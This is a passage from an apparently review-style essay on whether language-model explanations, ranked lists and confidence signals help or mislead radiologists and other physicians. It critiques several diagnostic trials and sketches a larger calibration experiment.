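An explanation might help an expert catch an error, or it might make the error more persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a trial with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases, either without help or with GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

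| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, percentage points | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong. Step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most, and it did not make them follow wrong diagnoses much more often than a bare answer did. This is evidence against the idea that detailed, fluent reasoning always makes experts less critical. Radiologists given a ranked list of alternatives repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice most often, even though such a list indicates uncertainty.

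This result is hard to interpret because the formats came from different prompts, and GPT-4 made different errors with each, on four to seven of the 20 cases. Some of its wrong first choices in the lists may have been diagnoses that a radiologist would have reached alone. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which explains part of the benefit. When the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

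Earlier studies of explanations are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not prevent this. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

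In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians at four levels of experience each diagnosed five cases, first alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and again after seeing its reasoning. The list helped physicians who were not blood specialists, but the specialists did not improve significantly. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians seldom improved, even after seeing the reasoning.

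Yu and colleagues describe lists that omit the right diagnosis as misleading, but their test is weak evidence of that. They grouped physicians who got worse with those who stayed the same, and one would expect no improvement from such a list. To show that the lists misled specialists, the study would have to count how often they abandoned a right diagnosis.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Three physicians ranked answers to 315 cases from OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o. They ranked o3 with tools first in 49% of cases, o3 without tools in 32%, and GPT-4o in 19%. The researchers counted a wrong answer in first place as overreliance. But the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so this measure can overstate how many wrong answers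 they would have used. Their preference for o3 with tools is clearer, and suggests that visible evidence increases trust. As in the dermatology study, that trust is useful only to the extent that the evidence helps physicians tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Showing experts how sure the model is

If experts can't infer a model's reliability from its wording, developers could show them how reliable it is. Dratsch suggested this after the mammography study. RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the study, says one possible remedy is to display the probability of each output.

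Experts would need someone else to check that these probabilities are accurate. A physician who sees one patient at a time can't easily notice that the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right only 65% of the time. Sánchez gives the example of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone other than its developer evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The system was not a language model, but a language model's calibration is just as hard to judge from individual cases.

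The closest test of this remedy is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They evaluated six written cases alongside a language model's recommendations. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, one group also received a "nudge" that showed the model's baseline accuracy and, for each case, a colour-coded confidence signal.

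The trial gives direct evidence on whether a warning can make physicians reject wrong recommendations, but it can't isolate the value of calibration, whatever the size of the effect. The nudge group received both a general statement about accuracy and the colours, so the statement alone might have made them more careful. Showing that the accuracy of the signal matters would require a separate group with poorly calibrated colours. Without that group, a signal that makes physicians doubt everything could look successful in cases with planted errors.

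The dermatology study gives some idea of how physicians respond to a crude confidence signal, in this case whether a citation appeared to support CORA's answer. Judged by a majority of three physicians, CORA was right on 93% of the questions where a citation supported its answer and on 66% of the others. The physicians followed CORA far more often when they thought a citation supported it. Their overall accuracy improved, even though they followed CORA too seldom on average and lost some right answers where the signal failed. Calibrated percentages could give finer distinctions, but no direct comparison shows whether they would improve physicians' decisions.

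### What remains untested

No published trial seems to have compared experts' errors when using a specialised model and a comparable general one, or when using two versions of a model that differ only in calibration. The claim that overconfident specialist models mislead expert reviewers is therefore inferred from separate results. Lay readers trust confident wording, and experts often follow wrong advice, but it is untested whether experts follow it because of the confident wording. Writing about automation bias, Sánchez likewise calls the danger of fluent, assured language plausible but not directly tested in the studies reviewed.

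Most of the evidence also comes from medicine. Comparable experiments with practising lawyers and professional code reviewers seem to be lacking, and the medical findings may not apply to them. A lawyer can look up a cited case and a programmer can run a test, so some errors are easy to check for. But confident wording could persuade the reviewer that no check is necessary. Experiments that present the sources or require a judgement on every answer would miss this effect.

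Studies also differ from practice in time pressure and consequences. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use fixed written cases instead of a consultation that unfolds as the physician asks questions. Reviewers might be more careful when a real patient or client could suffer, or less careful when they have hundreds of answers to approve. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The question therefore now arises in practice, but these claims don't establish whether a model's confidence misled anyone.

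Researchers could test whether overconfident answers mislead expert reviewers by showing the same answers to three groups of experts. One group would see no confidence scores, another the model's original percentages, and the third the percentages after recalibration. Since the answers would be identical, any differences in the experts' decisions would come from the confidence scores alone. Repeating the experiment with a specialised model and the general model it was trained from, on questions where both give the same answer, would show whether a label such as "medical model" increases experts' trust. Similar experiments could vary how confidently the answers are worded.

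Such a trial would have to be large because the relevant cases are rare. In the dermatology study, the physician was right and CORA wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions (6.5%). If experts kept their right answer in 65% of such cases with calibrated confidence and in 50% with overconfident answers, detecting the difference at 5% significance and 80% power would take about 170 such cases per group. Since only 6.5% of decisions would qualify, each group would need about 2,600 decisions, or about 160 physicians answering 16 questions each. The trial would need to be larger still to account for the similarity of decisions by the same physician.

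The mammography and AI-literacy studies both planted extra errors, which allows a smaller trial but also changes how much an expert should trust the model. Following confident answers may be sensible when the model is wrong 5% of the time but careless when it is wrong 30% of the time. A trial with planted errors would therefore have to report both how many wrong answers the experts accepted and how many right ones they rejected.
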